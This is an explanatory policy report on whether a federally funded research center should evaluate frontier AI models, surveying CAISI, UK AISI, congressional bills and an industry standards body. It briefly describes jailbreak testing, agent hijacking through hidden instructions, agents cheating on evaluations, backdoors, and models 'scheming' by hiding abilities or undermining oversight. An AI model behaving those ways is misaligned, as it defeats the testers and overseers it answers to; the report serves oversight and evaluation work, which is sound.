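# A Federally Funded Research Center for AI Evaluation and Safety: The Arguments For and Against

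## What a federally funded research center is, and how governments test AI now

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research organization that a United States government agency funds and a university, nonprofit or company runs under contract. Examples include Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds Mars rovers for NASA, and several divisions of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute.

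Since 2023, researchers and policy groups have proposed a center of this kind for artificial intelligence. Its staff would run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. They would focus on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Two government offices already do this work, mainly with public employees: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has had a different official name since autumn 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Much of the dispute over whether a contractor-run center would do it better concerns salaries, security clearances, computing power and who may give orders to whom.

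### How the form works

A sponsor and an operator share control of an FFRDC. The sponsor is the agency that creates the center, sets its purpose and approves its work. The operator is the outside organization that runs it and employs its staff. They sign a sponsoring agreement that sets the center's mission, limits and safeguards. The agreement lasts up to five years and can be renewed after a review.

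The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, allows this only for a long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor existing contractors can meet as effectively. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a background report for Congress, traces the form to the Second World War, when the government set up Los Alamos and Oak Ridge to help build the atomic bomb. Many people then thought federal employment was too rigid to attract and keep scientists, and many still do. An FFRDC's staff work for its operator, so many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to them. This is a large part of the appeal for people who want the government to have access to more AI specialists.

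The relationship between a center and its sponsor is meant to last. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964. Long terms give scientists a reason to join and give the center time to learn what its sponsor needs. Before creating a center, the sponsor must establish that no existing body could do the job, define the mission clearly, put cost controls in place, and make sure it has enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work.

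An FFRDC differs from other contractors mainly in its access to government data, other suppliers' confidential data, and federal employees and facilities, which its sponsor may extend well beyond what an ordinary contract allows. In return, the center must act in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest (other business that could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage), and disclose its activities fully to the sponsor. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts, though it may work for other agencies when the private sector lacks the capability. This restriction is useful for AI testing because a developer that hands over an unreleased model wants to know that the tester will not become a competitor. However, Gallo notes that the restriction does not extend to the operator's parent organization or to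 the parent's other subsidiaries.

As of February 2026, 12 agencies sponsored 41 centers. The Department of Energy sponsored the most, with 16, followed by the Department of Defense with 10. The centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, nearly all of it federal money, according to *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, a bulletin from NCSES, the government's science statistics office. The Energy Department supplied $18.2 billion and the Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI, supplied $102 million, according to NCSES's *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*. NCSES's *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) lists Commerce as the sole sponsor of only one center, a cybersecurity center run by the nonprofit MITRE, and as a joint sponsor of one other.

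Officials sort the centers into three types:

- Research and development laboratories, of which there are 26, develop and prototype new technology. Los Alamos is an example.
- Study and analysis centers, of which there are 10, advise agencies on policy and strategy. RAND's Arroyo Center does this for the Army.
- System engineering and integration centers, of which there are 5, help agencies design complex systems and check that they work. The Aerospace Corporation runs one for the Air Force.

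An AI testing center would not fit neatly into any of these categories. The Defense Department's definitions assign testing and verifying performance to the engineering centers, but the science of measuring a model is still immature and looks more like laboratory work. Federally funded research centers have, at least, been shifting toward more practical work. By Gallo's figures, basic research fell from 38% to 21% of their federally funded work between fiscal years 2007 and 2024, while applied research rose from 25% to 40%.

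### National laboratories and other near relatives

"National laboratory" usually refers to one of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories, but it is not a separate legal form. Sixteen of the 17 are FFRDCs that the government owns and contractors operate. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley, for instance, and a Honeywell subsidiary took over Sandia in 2017. Federal employees manage the seventeenth, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, and the department's own hiring rules apply there. The name doesn't always mean an Energy Department laboratory, since the Frederick National Laboratory for Cancer Research is an FFRDC of the Department of Health and Human Services.

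A university affiliated research center, such as Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, is the closest equivalent to an FFRDC. It also has a long-term relationship with one sponsor and access to sensitive information. But it must be part of a university and include education in its mission, and it has more freedom to compete for public and private contracts. All 15 of these centers work for the Defense Department, which oversees them less closely than its FFRDCs. The primary sponsor of a defense FFRDC must approve every piece of work before it goes on contract, whereas the military service or agency that sponsors a university center supervises policy and contracts.

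Ordinary contractors sell a defined product or service, get the information they need for that job, and compete for the next one. Leidos works this way when it sells information technology to federal agencies, although Leidos Biomedical Research operates the Frederick laboratory as an FFRDC. A grant-funded nonprofit can choose its own research questions. METR, which tests frontier models and is funded by philanthropy, needs no sponsor's approval for its research program, but it has no standing right to government data and needs developers' consent to access their unreleased models.

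### What testing a frontier model requires

A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon needs more than public access to it, starting with the developer's cooperation. In slides from March 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), CAISI's parent agency, says its agreements with developers provide privileged access to models before and after release, confidential exchange of results, and a waiver of the usual terms of service. Testers need the waiver because they deliberately do what those terms forbid. They "jailbreak" the model by looking for prompts that defeat its safeguards. They may also ask for a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, because refusals hide what the model can do.

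A test of an AI model needs good questions that the model has not seen. A recent example is DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI built with CAISI under a cooperative research agreement. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts selected its 600 questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Each question concerns ordinary chemistry that someone could also use to cause harm. Scale keeps the data private so that developers cannot train on it. The roughly 30 frontier models that Scale's researchers tested answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. More worryingly, the models often identified a dangerous use for the chemistry in a question but answered it anyway, with no sign of weighing the risk against the benefit.

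Testing agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, takes more engineering. CAISI's staff built an imitation of Google's office software from scratch and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. This let them study hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. They also wrote a program that uses evolutionary search to find attacks, keeping and varying the ones that work, and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. CAISI introduced it because fixed security tests tend to overstate how well models resist an attacker who adapts. Agents can also cheat on an evaluation to raise their score, and CAISI has published research on this problem. This work requires people who can build such systems and who know when to distrust a result.

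Computing power for testing an AI model costs less than for training one, because testers work on a model that someone else has already trained. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), estimates that training an industry-scale model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while the computing for evaluations costs millions a year, depending on the size of the effort.

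Some tests also require classified knowledge. For example, testers can't check whether a model can reveal classified information about a weapon unless they know that information themselves. CAISI relies partly on other agencies for this knowledge. It chairs a taskforce on AI and national security whose other members include the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

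### CAISI from 2023 to 2026

The American institute was originally called the US AI Safety Institute. According to EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*, it was announced in November 2023 at the AI safety summit hosted by Britain. It grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and was housed from the start at NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the developers Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

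In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute, still within NIST, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described its new role as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. The evaluations continued, although some observers had expected safety work to decline, and in May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated terms. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* adds that the new agreements provide for tests in classified settings and on models with weakened safeguards. By then CAISI had reportedly completed at least 40 evaluations.

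CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and declining to sign one breaks no law. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a classified threshold for models with strong cyber capabilities, but the testing framework that followed is also voluntary. Every change to the institute so far has come from the executive branch, which suggests that the next administration could remake it just as easily.

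The institute was renamed a second time in autumn 2026. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, carries the new name. The likely cause is Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 29 September. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order directs executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "artificial intelligence" on their websites and in other non-statutory documents, but leaves the legal definition of the technology unchanged. On 30 September, NIST modified its general AI topic page, which is now titled "Super intelligence". By 12 October, Reuters had used the institute's new name in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The dates and wording make it very probable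 that the order caused the renaming, but they are not official confirmation.

It is less clear how much of its work the institute still publishes. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report in June that officials had told the institute to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. NIST's news list includes assessments of two Chinese models from June and August 2026, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks, open for comment until February 2027. A November Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), therefore slightly overstates the change when it describes the institute as having stopped publishing its research. The institute seems to be withholding mainly its work on the leading American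 models, the ones the agreements cover.

### The British institute

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry responsible for AI policy. Like its American counterpart, it dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Both institutes sit within government, so comparing them gives some indication of what such an institute can do with more funding. The Associated Press reports that CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. The two have worked together since their early days, including on joint tests of models before release.

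### The case for a separate center and the case against

FAS supports a separate center, arguing that the Commerce Department cannot hire enough leading AI researchers under federal pay and recruitment rules. An FFRDC could draw on the same pool of researchers as industry while remaining independent of commercial interests. It could also offer them the freedom to work on basic questions and publish the answers, which many companies do not. Long contracts would let the center build expertise over many years, and FFRDCs already have rules for handling confidential data, which developers care about. Under the FAS plan, CAISI would remain in place to set technical policy and oversee the center, which would do the large-scale research.

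One objection to a new center is the time needed to set it up. FAS itself estimates about 18 months from the first announcement, and by then the frontier models would not be the ones the center's planners had in mind. Congress also has long-standing complaints about such centers, including weak oversight, contracts awarded without competition and "mission creep", the spread of a center's work beyond its original purpose. A new center would not automatically inherit the developers' cooperation, on which all pre-release testing depends. Developers now cooperate through CAISI, which the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, called "the right institutional home" when the May 2026 agreements came out. The rules also require a sponsor to be able to judge its center's work. If CAISI is too weak to test models well, it may also be too weak to supervise a contractor that does, and strengthening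 it enough to supervise would remove part of the reason for hiring the contractor. Britain's larger institute suggests that giving the existing office more money might achieve some of what supporters want from an FFRDC.

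## The proposals from 2023 to 2026 and the alternatives to them

Most of the proposals made since 2023 would assign AI testing to laboratories the government already funds, usually the Energy Department's, rather than create a new center. Only two of the main plans call for a new institution, one in Britain and one at the US Department of Commerce. The alternatives would enlarge CAISI, protect it by statute, or let AI companies run a standards body. Congress has not passed any of the bills.

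### Two plans for a new center

In June 2023, the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's policy organization, proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel. It would research and test safe AI and provide technical expertise to a British regulator, and later to an international one. The institute reasoned that controlling advanced AI was an unsolved research problem, so a regulator would need ready access to researchers. Sentinel was never built. The British government was already assembling its own team of technical experts, and it kept that team inside a ministry, where it became UK AISI.

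The American plan is more detailed. FAS wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a National AI Laboratory, or NAIL, as an FFRDC. FAS designed it around the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which involves Commerce in nearly two-fifths of its recommendations, so safety testing is only part of the job. NAIL's researchers would:

- develop measurements that predict how well a model will perform in real use, and help turn them into standards;
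- look for security problems in American and foreign models, including jailbreaks, hidden "backdoors" and leaks of sensitive data;
- judge whether a model or a chip is capable enough to warrant export controls;
- respond quickly to urgent developments, such as a newly discovered danger.

FAS also wants NAIL to encourage the adoption of American AI abroad. This could create a conflict of interest, because a laboratory that helps to sell American models has a reason to evaluate them leniently. Commerce would need to keep promotion separate from evaluation.

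Commerce and NIST would choose the operator. FAS mentions universities and nonprofits as candidates, including nonprofits that specialize in measuring AI. Federal agencies would request work, Commerce would approve it, and researchers could suggest topics. FAS says the sponsor should decide what the research must achieve and the laboratory should decide how, a rule of thumb it takes from experts consulted for a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs FFRDCs. FAS also wants NAIL and CAISI to share information often and even exchange staff.

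The plan has a small version and a full version. The small version, the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge (TACK), would be a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff and would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It could not handle all of Commerce's tasks under the Action Plan, but it could start sooner and show whether the idea works. The full version would take on all the tasks and could lead the work on international standards. For scale, FAS cites the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a defense FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff.

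TACK looks like the more sensible first step, since CAISI has shown that a small team can run useful evaluations. But that also weakens the case for TACK as a separate body. CAISI could probably add a few dozen people itself if Congress gave it the money and made hiring easier.

FAS does not propose giving either version the power to demand a model from a developer. NAIL would depend on voluntary access, as CAISI does now, and Commerce would still make the final decisions on matters such as export controls.

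Before creating NAIL, Commerce would have to show that no existing body can meet the need. FAS argues that SEI focuses on defense, MITRE's center at Commerce focuses on cybersecurity, and laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mainly use AI to speed up scientific discovery. This fairly describes what those centers do today, but it is weaker evidence that they couldn't evaluate frontier models if a sponsor asked and paid them to, and several other proposals assume that they could. NAIL remains a recommendation and is not on the government's 2026 list of FFRDCs.

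### New work for existing laboratories

The TEST AI Act, which senators first introduced in 2023, would direct NIST and the Energy Department to set up AI testbeds, which are controlled environments with the computers, data and tools that testers need. NIST would contribute its knowledge of measurement, and the department its laboratories' resources. The aim was to develop ways of testing AI systems, not to license them.

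Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski went further in 2024 with the Department of Energy AI Act, which proposed AI research centers at the national laboratories and a program to evaluate the security risks of AI. The findings in the Senate Energy Committee's *Department of Energy AI Act* emphasize that the 17 laboratories already have more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and decades of experience in advanced computing and machine learning. That is a good reason to use the laboratories' computers and knowledge of weapons, but it is less clear how many of the 40,000 could evaluate a frontier language model. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

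#### A compulsory program: S. 2938

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the toughest of the bills. According to Congress Docket's section-by-section summary, the bill covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold would miss some dangerous models.

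Every developer of a covered system would have to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data, model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and design details. A company that deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The Energy Department would have 90 days to start the program. Its testers would run classified tests, attack models with jailbreaks as sophisticated as those of real adversaries, and bring in independent assessors where feasible. The testers would look for "scheming", in which an AI deceives people by hiding its abilities or undermining oversight, and for situations where people lose control of a system. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks and possible safety measures.

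The bill requires developers to participate in the program in order to deploy a model, but as summarized, it does not authorize the department to block a model that performs badly if the developer has cooperated. Within 360 days, the secretary would have to draw on the test results to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress, and the options could include nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

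The summary places the program in the department but does not assign it to a particular laboratory. The contractor-run laboratories would probably do much of the testing, because they have most of the department's technical staff and computers. That would give the United States something close to an AI evaluation FFRDC without a new contract or name.

#### Nuclear risks only: H.R. 9965

A narrower bill, H.R. 9965, the AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act, followed in July 2026. Under the bill, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, would set up an evaluation program. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), the national laboratories would test whether advanced models reveal sensitive nuclear information, get around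 safety guardrails or behave deceptively.

Celeste Maloy, a Republican, told Deseret News (2026) that people in different parts of the government already evaluate risks to highly classified information. Her bill would turn such work into a formal program that tests models before public release. The tracker in AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on 27 July with one Democratic co-sponsor, and lists no later action.

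The bill's nuclear focus makes it easier to defend than S. 2938, because few people would dispute that the nuclear laboratories are the right place to check whether a model can reveal weapons secrets. However, this argument does not apply to every danger. The laboratories have no comparable monopoly on knowledge of software vulnerabilities, for example, and much of the expertise on deceptive AI is in companies and nonprofits.

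#### Laboratories that define the danger

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy outline from November, would use the Energy Department's laboratories differently, having them work with NIST and with defense, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would be modeled on the department's categories for nuclear facilities and on the biosafety levels that determine how laboratories handle dangerous germs. The agencies would have six months to publish the scale, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

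Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and facilities, to check that the safeguards match the risk. Government employees would do most of the checking, and contractor-run laboratories would help write the rules. The next proposal reverses those roles.

### Defense centers as assessors under Executive Order 14409

Under Executive Order 14409, officials compare a model's cyber capabilities with classified benchmarks, and a model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government may then ask the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model's first release to selected "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as part of a wider shift from AI safety, such as giving models human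 values, toward security against threats such as cyberattacks.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, helps write the benchmarks, and its director alone decides which models meet them. A memo in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. If the NSA wrongly designates a harmless model, the developer loses time and the government wastes effort. If it wrongly clears a dangerous one, the model is released without the extra precautions. Developers may also decide that taking part isn't worth the trouble, because they can't see the benchmarks or check that officials apply them consistently.

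FAS wants the Defense Department to give the testing to FFRDCs it already sponsors. It names four: SEI, MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. All have worked on AI or cybersecurity, hold the necessary clearances and have secure facilities. Their money comes from the government, so they have no obvious financial interest in whether a particular company's model passes the threshold. The process would have five steps:

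1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop the classified benchmarks, consulting NIST and White House officials. The order already provides for this.
2. **Task order.** A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department issues a task order, an instruction with money attached under an existing contract, to a suitable center. The developer gives the center access directly, under confidentiality and cybersecurity protections.
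3. **Evaluation.** The center's staff test the model on isolated, secure computers. They might check whether it can find and exploit software weaknesses and whether its safeguards withstand repeated jailbreaking. They keep full logs and the versions of the code they used.
4. **Report.** The center sends its sponsor a classified report with its methods, its results and the model's limitations. For each standard, the report marks the model as "exceeds threshold", "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold".
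5. **Decision.** The NSA director uses the report and the benchmarks to decide whether to designate the model.

The precedent is FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud computing services. Independent assessors examine a cloud provider's security and write a report, and a federal official then decides whether to accept the risk. The comparison supports separating the test from the decision. But FedRAMP's security requirements are public, so a company knows what it must meet, whereas the FAS plan would keep the benchmarks and the reports secret. A second technical opinion could help the NSA avoid errors, but it would do less to reassure developers, and the public would know about as much as it does now.

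The "undetermined" mark is sensible, since a model may fail a test only because the testers did not find the right way to bring out an ability. The mark could be common when testers have only 30 days. FAS gives no rule for handling models marked this way, which leaves the hardest cases to the NSA director.

FAS estimates that the work would need 38 to 58 staff-years annually, with 20 to 30 of them spent conducting 15 to 30 evaluations and the rest spent building secure systems and writing reports. Each model would take about one staff-year, or about a dozen people working at once to finish in 30 days. The total looks manageable, since it is less than 1% of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress allows for defense FFRDCs. FAS calls the estimate hypothetical, puts the first-year cost at $30 million to $75 million, and suggests a one-year pilot if the full amount isn't available.

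FAS argues against giving the job to CAISI because it lacks the staff to test enough models within 30 days, and because the national security agencies are unlikely to hand classified work to a public-facing institute. The first reason is plausible on CAISI's present budget. The second seems overstated, since CAISI's agreements of May 2026 already provide for classified tests and CAISI chairs a taskforce that includes the NSA.

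The plan also conflicts somewhat with FAS's argument for NAIL. FAS justifies a new center at Commerce by describing SEI as too focused on defense to meet the need, yet this plan recommends SEI as an assessor of frontier models. The two positions can both hold, because a classified test of hacking ability is a smaller job than a general science of AI measurement. But each evaluation that the defense centers did well would make it harder for Commerce to show that no existing center could do the work.

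FAS also recommends in the memo that NIST publish the qualifications for trusted partners after a period of public comment, so that early access goes to organizations with a real security need and not just to those with good connections. NIST could do this whether or not an FFRDC did any testing.

### A larger CAISI, or one protected by law

FAS has also published the main plan for keeping the work in government. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy fellow's proposal from mid-2025, would expand CAISI into "CAISI+". The expanded center would stay within NIST, where it would test advanced models for dangerous abilities and goals, assess emergencies, and research how to make AI reliable and controllable. The plan calls for 80 to 150 technical staff, special hiring powers and an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million.

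CAISI+ differs most clearly from an FFRDC in its emergency function. By law, the director of CAISI+ would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could contribute warnings to the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior national security officials. The contractor running an FFRDC could supply the analysis behind such a warning, but it would be odd for a contractor's employee to summon cabinet-level officials to a meeting.

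CAISI+ would begin with voluntary testing. FAS wants the White House to study whether the government needs power to require access to models, demand documents after an incident, or oversee large computing projects. Congress would receive annual reports, and its audit office would review the center after three years.

Even this plan relies on FFRDCs. CAISI+ would borrow classified computers from the Energy Department's laboratories while it built its own highly secure facility, and would continue to use the laboratories for less sensitive tests. The plan's target of full capacity by early 2027 now looks out of reach because CAISI's budget has not grown since the fellow wrote the memo.

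Other proposals would give the existing center a firmer legal basis. S. 3952, a Senate bill, would write CAISI into law. Another proposal is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft associated with Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would write existing federal AI programs into law and override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

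A statute would make it harder for an administration to abolish CAISI or change its mission at will. That protection is worth having because the executive branch has already remade the institute once. A statute alone would not bring more money, better pay or secure computers. Tying CAISI's future to a fight over state laws could also lose it votes. FAS supports a stronger CAISI but has opposed overriding state AI laws in the absence of federal action.

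### A standards body run by the companies

The alternative with the most political momentum in late 2026 would move part of the work out of government. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July. He called for a US-led standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, a self-regulatory organization that oversees them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency.

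By 15 September OpenAI had confirmed that it was working with other leading companies on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

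The companies had first wanted federal involvement. 李 (2026) writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same report, that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator. The draft stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

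The new body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its planners have not decided whether it should test models itself. Some think CAISI lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests and want the new body to add its own, but they have not decided how the two would divide the work. The new body would also write the criteria for which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round, and some people in the industry fear the standards could become a barrier to competitors.

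The White House then gave the idea some encouragement. In late September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed to an "Accord on Super Intelligence". It commits the companies to stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight, and encourages them to meet regularly to set standards. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

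Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, predicted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that Clayton would give the companies an "implicit green light" to establish a self-regulatory organization. Daws (2026) reports this forecast in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, but it is not an announced decision. Clayton knows the self-regulatory model well because he chaired the agency that supervises FINRA. By early December there was no public sign that the new body had launched.

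The companies' plan is less like FINRA than the comparison suggests. According to writers at Lawfare, a legal and security publication, three features separate a supervised organization like FINRA from voluntary self-regulation: statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The companies' plan, as reported, has no government oversight, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. Steele (2026), in an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that such organizations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

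Nguyen expects that companies left to themselves would measure safety too narrowly, and doubts that anyone would trust them to judge their own work. He suggests that the Super Intelligence Force use a national laboratory or FFRDC, such as Sandia or SEI, to help decide what the companies' body should measure for national security. The center would bring classified knowledge that an industry group does not have. Because the companies could still ignore its advice, Nguyen also wants a government overseer to hear complaints when they reject outside advice. He would also give companies that use AI, public-interest groups and government laboratories a place in the organization.

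### The proposals compared

| Type | Proposal | Sponsor and tester | Participation and final decision | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New center | Sentinel, UK (2023) | British government; a new national laboratory | Laboratory informs a regulator, which decides | Not built; Britain has UK AISI |
| New center | NAIL, small or full version | Commerce; a university or nonprofit operator | Voluntary; Commerce decides | Recommendation |
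| Existing laboratories | TEST AI Act (2023) | NIST and the Energy Department; shared testbeds | Develops test methods; no licensing of models | Not law |
| Existing laboratories | Department of Energy AI Act (2024) | Energy Department; national laboratories | Research and risk evaluation | Expired in January 2025 |
| Existing laboratories | S. 2938 (2025) | Energy Department; probably its laboratories | Compulsory; Congress decides on permanent oversight | Not law |
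| Existing laboratories | H.R. 9965 (2026) | National Nuclear Security Administration; national laboratories | Nuclear testing before public deployment | Introduced in the House |
| Existing laboratories | Hazard scale (2026) | Federal agencies and national laboratories set levels; federal examiners check companies | Examiners have full access to leading developers | Policy outline |
| Existing laboratories | Assessors under Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Defense Department; four existing FFRDCs | Voluntary; NSA director decides | Recommendation |
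| Inside government | CAISI+ (2025) | Commerce; mainly its own staff | Voluntary at first; director advises the president | Recommendation |
| Inside government | S. 3952 and the Great American AI Act | Commerce; CAISI | Gives CAISI a basis in law | A Senate bill and a House draft |
| Industry | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | AI companies; testing role undecided | Membership and enforcement unsettled | Planned; no sign of a launch |

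## How a new center is created and how long it takes

NIST took 17 months to create its cybersecurity center, the only FFRDC that the Commerce Department sponsors alone. The legally required notices took less than three of those months. Most of the rest was spent preparing and running the competition for an operator. The overhaul of federal purchasing rules that began in 2025 does little to shorten that work.

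### The rules after the overhaul

A 2025 executive order required officials to simplify the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, released a new Part 35 on research contracts on 24 July 2025 (*New Model Deviation Text Posted*, 2025). In *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06*, Commerce's senior procurement official, Bradley (2025), told the department's contracting officers to use the new part from 15 January 2026.

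The new text is a "class deviation", which lets agencies depart from the formal regulation until the council amends it. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), the council proposed the formal version of Part 35 on 18 September 2026 and gave the public 30 days to comment. Some of the council's proposed rules go further than the deviations. The council hoped to finish by the end of 2026, so an agency that announces a center in early 2027 should check the final wording for changes.

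The conditions for creating a center have moved from section 35.017-2 to 35.404. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 35 Crosswalk*, another law firm's comparison of the two texts, shows that most other sections on FFRDCs also remain under new numbers. The main change for a new center is to the public notice requirement. The old section 5.205(b) required at least three notices over 90 days, in the Federal Register and on the government's contracting website. The FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* requires only one notice, on the website, but the agency must still publish it at least 90 days before the contract.

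### What the sponsor must establish

An agency doesn't need a special act of Congress to create a center. NIST used the ordinary purchasing rules, although Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security explicit authority in 2002. The agency does need money, and FAS acknowledges that its proposed National AI Laboratory might depend on continuing support from Congress's appropriations committees. Section 35.406 (formerly 35.017-7) also requires defense agencies, Homeland Security and NASA to report to Congress and wait 60 days before running a new center with Defense Department money.

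The hardest condition to meet is that existing sources "cannot effectively meet" the need. Whether an AI center would satisfy it depends on what the center is for:

- **Nuclear secrets.** The condition fails. The weapons laboratories already have the knowledge, the clearances and the computers.
- **Cyberattacks.** It probably fails here too. FAS's own plan for Executive Order 14409 names four defense centers that could do this testing.
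- **A general science of AI measurement.** Commerce has a reasonable case. No existing center has the broad study of frontier models as its main purpose.

Section 35.402 also requires a comparison with alternatives that are not FFRDCs, so Commerce would have to explain why a larger CAISI, or more work by companies such as Scale AI, would not be enough. FAS's point about federal hiring and pay rules is a plausible answer, though the agency largely judges for itself whether it has met the requirement.

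A broad mission makes it easier to show that nobody else does the work. But section 35.404 also requires a mission clear enough to separate the center's work from everyone else's, and "AI evaluation" alone would overlap with a dozen organizations. Commerce would need a more specific mission, such as developing test methods for other laboratories to use and regularly testing new frontier models.

FAS expects CAISI to supply the government experts who judge the center's work. The agency must also control costs, keep funding reasonably steady, and notify the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Then the head of the agency must approve the center.

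FAS also lists a review by the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the part of the White House budget office that oversees purchasing. The current section 35.404 doesn't mention this review. Commerce might still consult the office, but the rule doesn't give the office a veto or set aside time for a review.

### From the notice to the first test

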